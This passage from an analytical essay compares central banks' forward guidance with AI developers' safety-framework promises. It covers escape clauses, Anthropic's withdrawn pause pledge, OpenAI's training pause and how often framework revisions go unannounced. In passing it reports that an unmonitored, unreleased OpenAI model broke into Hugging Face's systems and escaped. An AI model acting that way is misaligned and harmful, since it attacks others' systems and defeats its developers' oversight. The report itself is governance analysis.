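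The Bank of England's forward guidance had more explicit escape clauses, which it called "knockouts". Its policy committee intended not to raise its rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment, then 7.8%, had fallen to 7%. The guidance would lapse if the committee thought inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be 2.5% or higher, or if people's medium-term inflation expectations were no longer well anchored. It would also lapse if a separate committee judged that low rates were a serious threat to financial stability that regulators couldn't otherwise contain.

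The Bank of England never used the knockouts. It had expected unemployment to take about three years to fall to the 7% threshold, but that happened within months. In February 2014 the bank replaced the threshold with a broader statement about how much spare capacity the economy had. Its next change in rates, in August 2016, was a cut. As in the American case, the bank honoured the wording but lost some credibility as a guide to its own actions. In June 2014 a member of Parliament compared the bank to an "unreliable boyfriend", after the governor had hinted that a rate rise might come sooner than investors expected.

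From March 2020, the Reserve Bank of Australia supported its guidance by buying government bonds to hold the yield on three-year debt at about 0.25%, a target it lowered to 0.1% in November. It also said that it would not raise its main rate until inflation was sustainably between 2% and 3%, and from February 2021 it added that it did not expect to meet this condition until 2024 at the earliest. Formally, the 2024 date was a forecast and not part of the promise.

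In October 2021, higher inflation figures led investors to expect interest rates to rise earlier than the Reserve Bank of Australia had indicated, and the yield on the bond it was targeting jumped far above 0.1%. The bank stopped defending the target and, several days later, on 2 November, announced that it had abandoned it. It raised its main rate the following May. In a later review, the bank described its exit from the yield target as disorderly and acknowledged damage to its reputation. In November 2022 the governor, Philip Lowe, apologised to people who had borrowed because of the guidance.

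The bank also reviewed its guidance on its main rate. The review found that the guidance had helped to lower funding costs when rates could hardly fall further, according to *Current Issues in Forward Guidance*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note (Adrian, 2026). But the public had understood the date in the guidance as a promise, so the bank lost credibility when rates rose.

In July 2021, the European Central Bank tied its guidance on interest rates to inflation rather than to a date. It expected to keep rates at or below their existing level until it saw inflation reaching 2% well before the end of its forecast period and staying there, and until underlying inflation had also made enough progress. It had also said that it would stop buying additional bonds before it raised rates. The bank's president, Christine Lagarde, told reporters at the time that its governing council "didn't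 have unanimity" on the details (FXStreet, *Lagarde speech*, 2021).

Inflation was 5% by the end of 2021, but the ECB's forecast showed it falling back to 1.8% in 2023 and 2024, so the condition for raising rates was not met. The bank's staff had underestimated inflation, and because the guidance depended on their forecasts, each underestimate gave the bank a reason to wait. The ECB did not conclude that its conditions had been met until June 2022, when inflation was above 8%. It then announced a rise of a quarter of a percentage point for July, but in July it raised rates by half a point and gave up forward guidance.

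The ECB kept to its wording for most of a year, which may have led to higher inflation, while the Australian bank gave up its yield target and damaged its reputation. Adrian describes this as the basic choice facing any bank whose guidance no longer suits the economy. The three earlier banks never seriously faced it, because inflation stayed low enough after 2009 that keeping rates down did little harm. Their better record may therefore be due more to luck than to how they designed their promises.

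### Dates, thresholds and open-ended wording

If people believe a central bank's guidance about interest rates, they should react less to economic news, because an unexpectedly good jobs report no longer brings the next rise closer. In *Can More Public Information Raise Uncertainty?* (2019), Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues used this idea to compare kinds of guidance across countries. They found that forward guidance generally made bond yields less sensitive to news, but guidance that named a date in the near future made them more sensitive.

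Their explanation is that investors also learn from market prices, which combine what many people know. When a central bank names a date, investors rely on it and put less of their own knowledge into prices, so prices become less informative. A distant date or a firm condition gives investors enough information to make up for this loss, but a near date may not.

Some evidence suggests that open-ended wording can also work. In July 2013 the ECB began to say that it expected rates to stay low for "an extended period", without giving a date or threshold. Andrade and Ferroni found that investors mostly treated its statements about future rates as forecasts before 2012 and as commitments afterwards. The share treated as forecasts, or the Delphic share, was smaller when the bank's presidents used less of their traditional language about never pre-committing. However, rates reached zero in the same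 period, which gave the ECB a new reason to make promises, so the wording may not fully explain the change.

No kind of guidance seems to have been as powerful as theory predicts. In standard economic models, a promise about interest rates several years away has an enormous effect on spending today. Del Negro and colleagues call this the forward guidance puzzle. Andrade and Ferroni found much more moderate effects after removing the Delphic part. Other economists have explained the gap by assuming that households can't borrow freely, don't look far ahead, or doubt that others have heard the promise.

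A strong effect can also be undesirable. Adrian warns that guidance can make markets too calm. Financial firms often limit their borrowing according to how much prices have been moving, so when a central bank's promise reduces those movements, the firms borrow more and take larger risks. This leaves them exposed if the bank changes its plans, and more people will have acted on a promise that fails if they believed it completely.

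### What happens after a reversal

There have been too few reversals to estimate precisely how much they damage trust in central banks, and the largest ones coincided with the worst inflation in decades. That inflation would have damaged trust even if the banks had given no guidance on future rates. Adrian lists three possible explanations for the banks' slow response after the pandemic: they forecast badly, they reacted too slowly when the forecasts changed, or their earlier guidance held them back. These explanations are hard to separate, particularly for the ECB, whose guidance and forecasts were linked.

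Missed forecasts seem to do less harm than broken promises. In 2021 the Federal Reserve projected at most one small rate rise by the end of 2023, but it began raising rates in the first half of 2022. Sweden's central bank published rate forecasts in 2009 and 2010 that were badly wrong. Econs concludes that these errors somewhat undermined investors' confidence in the Swedish bank's projections, but that inaccurate forecasts have not yet seriously damaged any central bank's reputation.

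This distinction protects a bank only if the public also makes it. According to *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), a review from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the public often treats guidance as unconditional even when a bank explicitly ties it to economic developments. Australian borrowers treated a date that was only a forecast as a promise. If people did the same in the two-period example, the escape clause would fail, because the bank would lose their trust even if it had warned them.

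The damage is not necessarily permanent. In a June speech, *Back to basics in an uncertain environment*, Lagarde (2026), the ECB president, reported that market interest rates began rising in March, after the war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, but that the bank did not act until June. Four years after the ECB abandoned its guidance, investors evidently still expected it to respond to inflation. But it had raised rates faster than ever before in the meantime, so its actions probably did more than its words to restore confidence.

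Institutions that start with less credibility may gain less from making promises. *Central Bank Communication in Times of Uncertainty* (Caselli, Charry and colleagues, 2026) examines eleven European central banks. When inflation became more uncertain, banks in advanced economies talked more about the future, while those in emerging economies talked more about the past. The researchers suggest that a bank may need credibility before forward-looking statements can work, but caution that the two groups also differ in other ways, such as their exchange rate policies.

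### Central banks retreat from promising

The BIS review covers 25 central banks. More than 55% of them described the likely direction of future policy in their statements during the 2010s, but only 20% did in 2025. Over the same period, more banks began publishing numerical forecasts of their own interest rates or showing how rates might change in different scenarios, although each practice is still limited to a minority of banks. About half of the 25 now give neither a verbal indication nor a forecast.

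How far central banks have retreated from forward guidance depends on what counts as forward guidance. Caselli and colleagues report that over 60% of the European central banks in their survey still communicate explicitly about the likely path of policy. They count more kinds of statement than the BIS does and use a different sample.

At the ECB's annual conference in Sintra, Portugal, on 1 July 2026, Lagarde said that her one regret was "to have felt bound and compelled by forward guidance". Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that "you can get locked into it very easily" and that guidance is harder to remove than to introduce. Axios' *Top central bankers are eager to rewrite the playbook* (2026) reports that Kevin Warsh, the new chairman of the Federal Reserve and a longstanding critic of the practice, was delighted. He objects that announcing rate changes in advance limits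 a bank's options, according to The New York Sun's *Warsh Finds Support From European Central Bank Leaders on Ending Forward Guidance* (2026).

This complaint is odd in theory, because Odyssean guidance works only if it limits a bank's options. Bailey and Lagarde could reasonably reply that they committed themselves to guard against very low inflation and then faced high inflation. That supports writing better escape clauses as much as it supports making no promises. Officials who raised rates late also have some reason to blame the guidance instead of their own judgement.

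Central bankers disagree about what should replace forward guidance. Lagarde favours "framework guidance", in which the ECB explains how it makes decisions without indicating what it will decide. The ECB names three criteria: the outlook for inflation, underlying inflation, and how strongly its rates are affecting the economy. Lagarde said at Sintra that investors "will have to do a bit of homework" (published in Italian in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Sintra*). The ECB now says in its statements that it is "not pre-committing to a particular rate path" (quoted in Ehrmann 2025).

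Lagarde's evidence for the new approach is mixed. Besides the rise in market rates in 2026, she cites April 2025, when new American tariffs led investors to expect the ECB to cut its rate to as low as 1.5%. The bank waited to see the tariffs' effects and stopped at 2%. She presents this as a success because the bank had time to think. But investors misjudged the outcome by half a percentage point even though they knew the bank's criteria, so knowing how an institution decides is not enough to predict what it will do.

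Lane (2026), the ECB's chief economist, gives two reasons in *The practice and science of monetary policy communication* for the bank not to go further and state a conditional path for rates. All 27 members of its governing council would have to discuss the path, and people might rely too heavily on such statements.

Warsh seems less willing than Lagarde to explain how his committee will respond to the economy. Adrian sides with Lagarde in a note published in August. He would reserve explicit promises for exceptional conditions, such as rates near zero, but he argues that a central bank is opaque if it says only that its decisions will depend on the data. Unless it explains which data matter and how, outsiders can't distinguish its policy from unrestricted discretion.

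An institution may not be able to stay silent about its plans, because people will look for hints in whatever it does say. When Warsh spoke at Jackson Hole in August, he repeated that he wanted a "quieter" Federal Reserve and gave no guidance about its next meeting. He also said that unless he was confident that underlying inflation was falling fast enough, "we have work to do". *A BACKWARD, LESS FOGGY FED* (Constâncio, 2026), by a former vice-president of the ECB, reports that investors put the chance of a September rise at 35% before the speech and 55% two hours after it.

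### Lessons for other institutions

AI developers, like central banks, publish promises that they may later want to escape, and they write escape clauses into their safety frameworks. Central banks' experience suggests that any institution that publishes such promises should first make clear whether it is forecasting or promising. "We expect to publish the results by June" and "We will publish the results by June, even if they are embarrassing" may sound alike to a casual reader, but only the second gives that reader grounds to complain if the results are late. If the institution doesn't make the difference clear, people are likely to assume it is making a promise, as they did in Australia.

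A condition also needs to be as prominent as the promise it limits, and outsiders should be able to check it. Anyone could check the American and British thresholds against official unemployment figures, while the ECB's condition depended on its own forecasts. But the number that is easiest to verify may be a poor measure of what matters, and both unemployment thresholds turned out to be poor guides to when rates should rise. An institution can reduce this problem by using the number to decide when it must review the promise, and by explaining in advance what else it will consider.

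An AI developer should also plan how to withdraw a promise. The Bank of Canada and the Reserve Bank of Australia both had good economic reasons to change course. The Bank of Canada explained its reasons and told people that its commitment had ended before it raised rates. The Reserve Bank of Australia stopped defending its target without first explaining why, and let investors discover the change.

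Outsiders can best judge whether to believe an institution by looking at what it did when its promises were hard to keep. A long record of kept promises is weak evidence if the institution would have done the same things anyway. One promise that it kept despite the difficulty, or broke as soon as keeping it became difficult, is more informative than years of easy ones.

Explaining how decisions are made is a good substitute for a promise when people are mainly unsure how the institution will interpret new information. Central banks are mostly in this position now that rates are well above zero, which is partly why they can give up forward guidance. An explanation is a poor substitute when people already understand the institution's reasoning but worry that it will be tempted to act differently later. In the two-period example, the public did not believe the central bank because they knew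 exactly how it would decide.

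## Escape clauses and withdrawn pledges in AI safety policies

An AI developer that promises to pause when a model reaches a certain threshold faces the same time inconsistency as a central bank that promises low interest rates. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer has already gained whatever trust the promise earned, and keeping the promise would let rivals catch up. Some developers have therefore written clauses that loosen their commitments if competitors are less careful. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally.

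### Clauses that depend on competitors

An escape clause protects a developer's credibility only if outsiders can check whether its condition holds, and conditions about competitors are hard to check. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a clause from April 2025 that lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Preparedness Framework v2* requires OpenAI to first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

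OpenAI has to tell outsiders when it uses the clause, but they would find it harder to judge whether it was right to do so. Independent testers can measure some of a rival model's abilities, but comparing two companies' safeguards would require information that both companies mostly keep private.

Google DeepMind's condition is looser. In version 2.0 of its framework, the company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not specify which developers would have to do so or how similar their safeguards would have to be. Readers therefore cannot tell from other companies' frameworks whether Google DeepMind considered its condition met.

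Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced a clause that creates a duty to delay when competitors are far behind, rather than removing a duty when they are careless. The requirement applies only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its "highly capable" model, and it lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

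The duty therefore ends when Anthropic changes its opinion, which outsiders can't observe. They also can't see the unreleased models that determine the size of the lead. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether the clause applies and will have to use its best judgement. If leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, the clause may seldom apply for long.

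The policy does require some disclosure. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, its Risk Report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outsiders could learn that Anthropic had relied on its competitors' conduct, though perhaps months after the decision and with some details redacted. A developer could also let an outside body decide whether it has a significant lead, much as the Bank of England left the judgement on one of its knockouts to a separate committee.

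Anthropic's policy also had an escape clause before 2026. GovAI traces it to version 1.0, where it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 extended it to cases where any developer had passed, or would imminently pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. A coder who counts each escape clause as one condition would record no change between these versions, although the condition had become far more likely to be met.

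GovAI describes the 2026 revision as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards for future models and reserve the right to lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. In theory, both designs could lead to the same safeguards in the same circumstances, but when nobody can tell what competitors are doing, the starting point is likely to determine which safeguards apply.

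### Why Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment

Anthropic's main reason was that its own restraint might not make the world safer. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the field's pace and more cautious ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism.

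Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts more weight on flaws in the old policy. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, he writes that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time except pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

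He also argues that the evidence about risk is rarely clear enough for a company to justify a pause to the rest of the world. Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a strong enough case that its models' risks were low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risks were high. A company that paused in this "grey zone" might seem to be raising a false alarm.

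The old policy could also have discouraged honest testing. GovAI points out that a developer has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so would force it to pause. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's risk assessments were under "distortive pressure". A weaker promise might therefore produce more accurate information about the models, but outsiders would have to trust the developer's account.

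### The case that Anthropic moved the goalposts

Critics can reply that competition was foreseeable when Anthropic made the promise. METR's original proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky helped to develop, had discussed what to do if less cautious companies rushed ahead. It suggested that a developer could continue in some circumstances, but should tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky also says the poor prospects for regulation were not very recent news. If neither problem was new, one obvious change was that the thresholds at which the promise would become burdensome had come closer. Time inconsistency predicts that a developer would abandon its promise at that point.

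The timing gives the critics further support. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic admitted that it was struggling to rule out one of its AI research thresholds, the automation of an entry-level researcher's work. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to explain how it had mitigated the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the threshold with the higher of its two old AI research thresholds and no longer committed the company to give that explanation.

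The practical loss may be smaller than this sequence suggests. Anthropic's sabotage risk reports and its new Risk Reports cover some of the same ground. GovAI also notes that the company did not lower any existing safeguards. It weakened its commitments about how it would handle more capable models in future.

Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company is responsible for this. But he objects to treating the policy as a "sacred cow" and wants people to judge each revision on its merits. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had viewed later changes the way his critics do.

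This defence suggests that the first version was so ambitious partly because one of the people who shaped the idea expected companies to revise it. Readers who saw the promise as binding relied on it more than he intended, much as Australian borrowers relied on a date that their central bank regarded as a forecast.

GovAI argues that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have pushed governments and other companies to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends its decision to continue would not have the same effect. GovAI is also concerned that other developers might cite Anthropic's revision as a reason to weaken their own commitments without publishing similar reports.

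### Strong promises and credible ones

GovAI nevertheless concludes that Anthropic was right to be open about its constraints. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind competitors. It could have kept the promise but used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why, and published more about its risks. GovAI prefers the last because a commitment that a company won't follow is worth little.

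A simple calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose a strong promise would reduce risk by 10 units if the developer kept it, and a weak promise would reduce risk by 4. If the developer has a 20% chance of keeping the strong promise and a 90% chance of keeping the weak one, their expected benefits are:

> strong promise: 0.2 × 10 = 2.0
>
> weak promise: 0.9 × 4 = 3.6

The strong promise is better than the weak one only if the developer has more than a 36% chance of keeping it. GovAI was less worried about the change than others were, partly because it had already thought an actual pause unlikely.

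However, the calculation omits what a strong promise can achieve before anyone has to keep it. Karnofsky believes the old policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because it gave many teams a shared target that would be embarrassing to miss. If this preparation is worth 2 units, the strong promise is worth 4 in total, which makes it the better option. But the effect may not last, as Karnofsky found that the next level's requirements were too daunting to create the same urgency. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline was far away.

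Withdrawing one promise can also make the next one less credible. If dropping the pause commitment made it easier for Anthropic to drop others, and the chance of its keeping the weak promise fell from 90% to 50%, the weak promise would be worth only 2 units, the same as the strong promise without its preparatory effect. GovAI reports that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, and thinks the company can regain that trust only by following through on the new policy.

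Anthropic also had options between a pause commitment and no commitment. GovAI suggests it could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required board approval for any release above a set capability level. These promises would be less ambitious than a pause, but Anthropic could keep them whatever its competitors did, and outsiders could check them more easily than a claim about its lead.

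### The dispute over ASL-4

Anthropic had faced a similar complaint a year earlier. It groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and in 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. A journalist then pointed out that the company's policy at the time did not define ASL-4 as promised.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had redefined the levels to refer to sets of safeguards instead of models. Anthropic later added that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. This was correct, but the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was approaching the next level, and the policy did not include those.

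Anthropic had disclosed the change, but more clearly in its changelog than in the summary on its website. In the changelog for version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment, explaining that capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, so defining the next level's tests in advance would add unnecessary complexity. In the website summary, it described the revision as minor and mentioned a new promise to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It did not mention the promise this replaced, so someone who read only the summary would not have known that a commitment had been dropped.

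The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could update its policy "at any time". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This process makes a hasty change less likely, but it gives the people relying on a promise no say in whether the company keeps it.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders on 14 May, eight days before it launched Opus 4. Critics objected to the company lowering a standard just before it had to meet it, and said that outsiders could not tell whether it had met the old one. Anthropic argued that the biological and chemical threats at this level involved large numbers of people misusing a model, and that these people were more likely to get access by bypassing its safeguards than through theft by an employee.

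Defenders of late changes reply that a developer learns most about a risk as the risk gets closer, so even an unbiased company would sometimes lower a standard at the last minute. They value voluntary frameworks partly as commitments, but mainly because the frameworks disclose how a company currently thinks about risk, which lets people criticise its reasoning and press for something better.

This is a reasonable defence of changing a framework, but it makes advance notice more important. If the purpose of a framework is to let people criticise a company's thinking, they need to see a change before the company acts on it. Even some who accept the defence think companies should set out how they will make changes and allow a short period for public comment. The defence is weaker for promises that a company used to win trust, because people who relied on them needed to know what the company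 would do later as well as what it currently thought.

### Where OpenAI's rewrite stands

In August 2026 OpenAI acted on a burdensome commitment in its safety framework and then announced that it would rewrite the framework. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the framework's highest level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model at this level during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

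OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra research tasks had stopped until they could meet stricter security rules. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development because of safety concerns.

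OpenAI made a considerable sacrifice to keep this commitment, but the framework may not have been the only reason it did so. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems, and the company gave both events as reasons for slowing down. It might have paused much of the work after the breach even without a framework.

OpenAI, which still had a binding rule for its most dangerous models, slowed down, while Anthropic, which had dropped its unilateral pause commitment, did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The contrast between the companies can't show that the wording of their commitments made the difference, because they had different models and different incidents to deal with.

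OpenAI wants its new safety framework to combine monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the existing framework dates from 2023, and models are now approaching or reaching thresholds that were hypothetical then. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped in the Hugging Face breach because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

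OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its framework by early December 2026. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the critical threshold and linked to the April 2025 framework as the basis for that decision. Later that month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk backed by evidence. The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's safeguards from training to deployment, but did not present them as a new version of the framework.

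Researchers should also avoid mistaking OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework for the rewrite. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices meet Californian and European requirements, but said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

An index based on OpenAI's framework would show no change since April 2025, although the company has paused training and introduced much stricter monitoring. When the new version appears, the most important commitment to trace will be the duty to control critical risks during development, which is the framework's most demanding rule. OpenAI could weaken that rule even while adding dozens of commitments on monitoring. OpenAI did not mention the competitor clause in its August announcement, so there is still no good evidence of how the company would apply it.

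### Lost resolve or a more truthful forecast

Suppose a developer changes "We will pause" to "We will pause if we have a significant lead". It may once have been willing to pause while competitors continued and then changed its mind, or it may never have been willing, in which case the new sentence is a more truthful forecast. The edit counts as a weakening either way, and every text-based score would be the same.

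Other evidence can make one explanation more likely. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine it:

> new odds of lost resolve = old odds × (chance of the evidence if resolve was lost ÷ chance of the evidence if the forecast improved)

Suppose a researcher initially thinks a policy change is equally likely to reflect lost resolve or a more truthful forecast, so the odds of lost resolve are 1. The change took effect in the month before a major release. If 60% of changes due to lost resolve take effect in that month, but only 20% of changes due to more truthful forecasting do, the odds rise to 3, or a 75% probability of lost resolve. Now suppose the developer had published a draft two months before the change took effect. If developers do this for 10% of changes due to lost resolve and 40% of changes due to more truthful forecasting, the odds fall to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, or a 43% probability.

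These percentages are invented, and nobody has enough cases to estimate the real ones. The calculation also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once the explanation is known. Still, it shows why researchers should record the circumstances of a change as well as its direction.

It is useful to record how much notice a developer gave before changing its policy. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, and it released version 3.0 on that day. OpenAI has given more than three months' notice of its rewrite, but the notice did not include a draft that people could criticise. California's law allows a developer to publish its justification up to 30 days after a change, so a developer can comply without giving any notice.

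Researchers should record how soon a model release followed a policy revision, and whether a model was already close to the threshold that changed. A short gap can be a coincidence. If a developer releases a model every two months, a revision on a random date has about a 13% chance of falling within the eight days before a release. Anthropic's change to its security standard is more suspicious than its timing alone would make it, because the company was about to apply that standard to Opus 4.

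Stated reasons for loosening or withdrawing a commitment are most helpful when outsiders can test them. Outsiders can check whether the reason was new, since a problem the developer knew about when it made the promise is a poor explanation for withdrawing it. They can also check whether the developer restores the commitment when the reason no longer applies. For example, a company that loosened a rule because its competitors were careless should tighten it again if they become more careful. Anthropic's rule about matching careful competitors commits it to something like this.

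If safety frameworks were unbiased forecasts of what developers would do, later revisions should make them stricter about as often as looser. Zhu found that 75% of material changes to existing commitments weakened them. A single discovery that affected every developer, such as fiercer competition than expected, could explain some of this imbalance without any loss of resolve. But if the pattern continues, developers will probably do somewhat less than their current frameworks promise, even when they sincerely intend to follow them.

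## What developers disclose about revisions, and how scoring may change what they write

Outsiders usually learn what changed in a safety framework from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. If the developer omits a weakened commitment from that account, few people will notice. Zhu compared these accounts with the texts and found that developers clearly identify only a little over a third of their material changes. Publishing such figures regularly might push developers to explain their revisions better, but it might also lead them to word their documents to score well. Companies already adapt their financial reports to the computer programs that read them.

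### The silent revision rate

Zhu labels a material change "announced" if the developer's account conveys both the change and its direction, "partially announced" if it mentions only the commitment or subject, and "silent" if it does neither. Only the developer's own publications count, so Karnofsky's long personal post about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy did not affect the company's figures.

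The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

> strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
>
> lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Microsoft's revision of February 2026 contains 21 material changes, including additions. Microsoft announced 3 of them, partially announced 5 and left 13 unannounced. The strict rate is (13 + 5) ÷ 21 = 0.86, and the lenient rate is 13 ÷ 21 = 0.62. One of the partial announcements was about the change from six-monthly to yearly discussions of how to improve the framework. In its changelog, Microsoft described this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Readers could tell that the interval had changed, but many would probably guess that regulators had made it shorter.

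Eight of the twelve version pairs that Zhu traced have some account of the changes. These eight pairs contain 392 material changes, of which 64% are silent by the strict standard (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) and 30% by the lenient one (26% to 35%). Developers partially announced the 34% that are silent only by the strict standard.

The rates depend on the unit of counting. A developer that describes a revision by theme will seem to disclose less if the coder divides each theme into many commitments. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation for whole sections, counting a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

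The lenient rate also depended on the coder's judgement. It was 53% before Zhu re-examined the disputed codes and moved 80 changes from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only slightly, from 67% to 64%, so it is the safer figure to quote.

Changes coded as "announced" were not always disclosed clearly. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped a commitment to delete a model's weights in certain circumstances. Zhu coded this as announced because Anthropic had explained that it was replacing its hardest unilateral commitments with "more realistic" ones. Few readers would have inferred from that explanation that the commitment to delete weights was gone.

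### Redlines, changelogs, posts and nothing at all

Developers have accounted for their revisions in four ways:

| Form of account | Version pairs | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redline (a copy with every edit marked) | 5, all Anthropic's | 0%, by definition | 0%, by definition |
| Itemised changelog | 6, of which 5 traced | 61% | 29% |
| Narrative, usually an announcement post | 4, of which 3 traced | 70% | 32% |
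| None | 4, all xAI's | undefined | undefined |

The gap between changelogs and narratives could easily be due to chance. Of the 56 ways to label three of the eight pairs as narratives, 13% produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.

Longer accounts were not much better at disclosing changes. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0, but 67% of the changes were silent by the strict standard. Google DeepMind's 358-word changelog for its own version 3.1 had the lowest strict rate of the eight pairs, at 48%. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower strict rates (a rank correlation of −0.58, compared with −0.24 for length in words). Zhu takes this as evidence that listing changes helps, but the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes to be covered, so the eight pairs are only weak evidence.

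The better evidence for listing comes from Anthropic's redline of version 3.1, which marks all five material changes. If Anthropic had published only its changelog and version-history entry, two of the five would have been silent by the strict standard. The redline gets a perfect score partly because it doesn't have to state the direction of a change, as a changelog does. Anthropic never stated the direction of those two changes, so under the changelog rule they would count as silent and the redline's strict rate would be 40%. Readers can usually work out the direction from a redline, though, because it puts the old and new wording side by side.

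xAI has no rate at all, which creates a problem for any ranking. A developer could avoid a bad score by publishing no account of its revisions. Counting all 88 of xAI's material changes as silent would remove this loophole. It would also raise the overall strict rate from 64% to 71%, and the lenient rate from 30% to 43%.

The silent revision rate does not cover files that developers replace without a new version label. In August 2025, two days after publishing its framework, xAI replaced the file in this way to remove "AISI", a common abbreviation for a government AI safety institute, from a list of organisations involved in choosing topics for its biological weapons filter. Zhu judged the edit immaterial, but making that judgement required a copy of the first file. The Midas Project's Watchtower helps by logging edits that companies do not announce. According to Gallagher, it also tracks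 apparent violations of the policies.

### How developers describe weaker commitments

Developers announced their strengthened commitments more clearly than their weakened ones. These are the figures for changes to existing commitments in the eight pairs with an account, where "weakened" includes commitments that developers removed or relocated:

| | Announced | Partially announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
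| Weakened (187) | 57 (30%) | 69 (37%) | 61 (33%) |
| Strengthened (54) | 26 (48%) | 12 (22%) | 16 (30%) |

By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings are silent. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the changes were independent. By the lenient standard, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings are silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers omitted both kinds of change about equally often, but when they did mention a change, they were more likely to leave out its direction if it was a weakening. For example, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions in the revision that removed "2x" from one of them.

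The strict gap appears in seven of the eight pairs. If each pair were a coin toss, seven or more would match the overall result only 3.5% of the time. But the gap is two percentage points in one pair, and half of the pairs have four or fewer strengthenings. The gap is reversed in Anthropic's first revision, where 45% of weakenings and 60% of strengthenings were silent.

The result also depends on the distinction between announced and partially announced changes, where other coders disagreed with Zhu most. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real gap, but a coder who expected developers to be vague about weakenings could create a false one. Zhu both wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed codes, so independent human coders should check this finding first.

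### Secrecy without a secret

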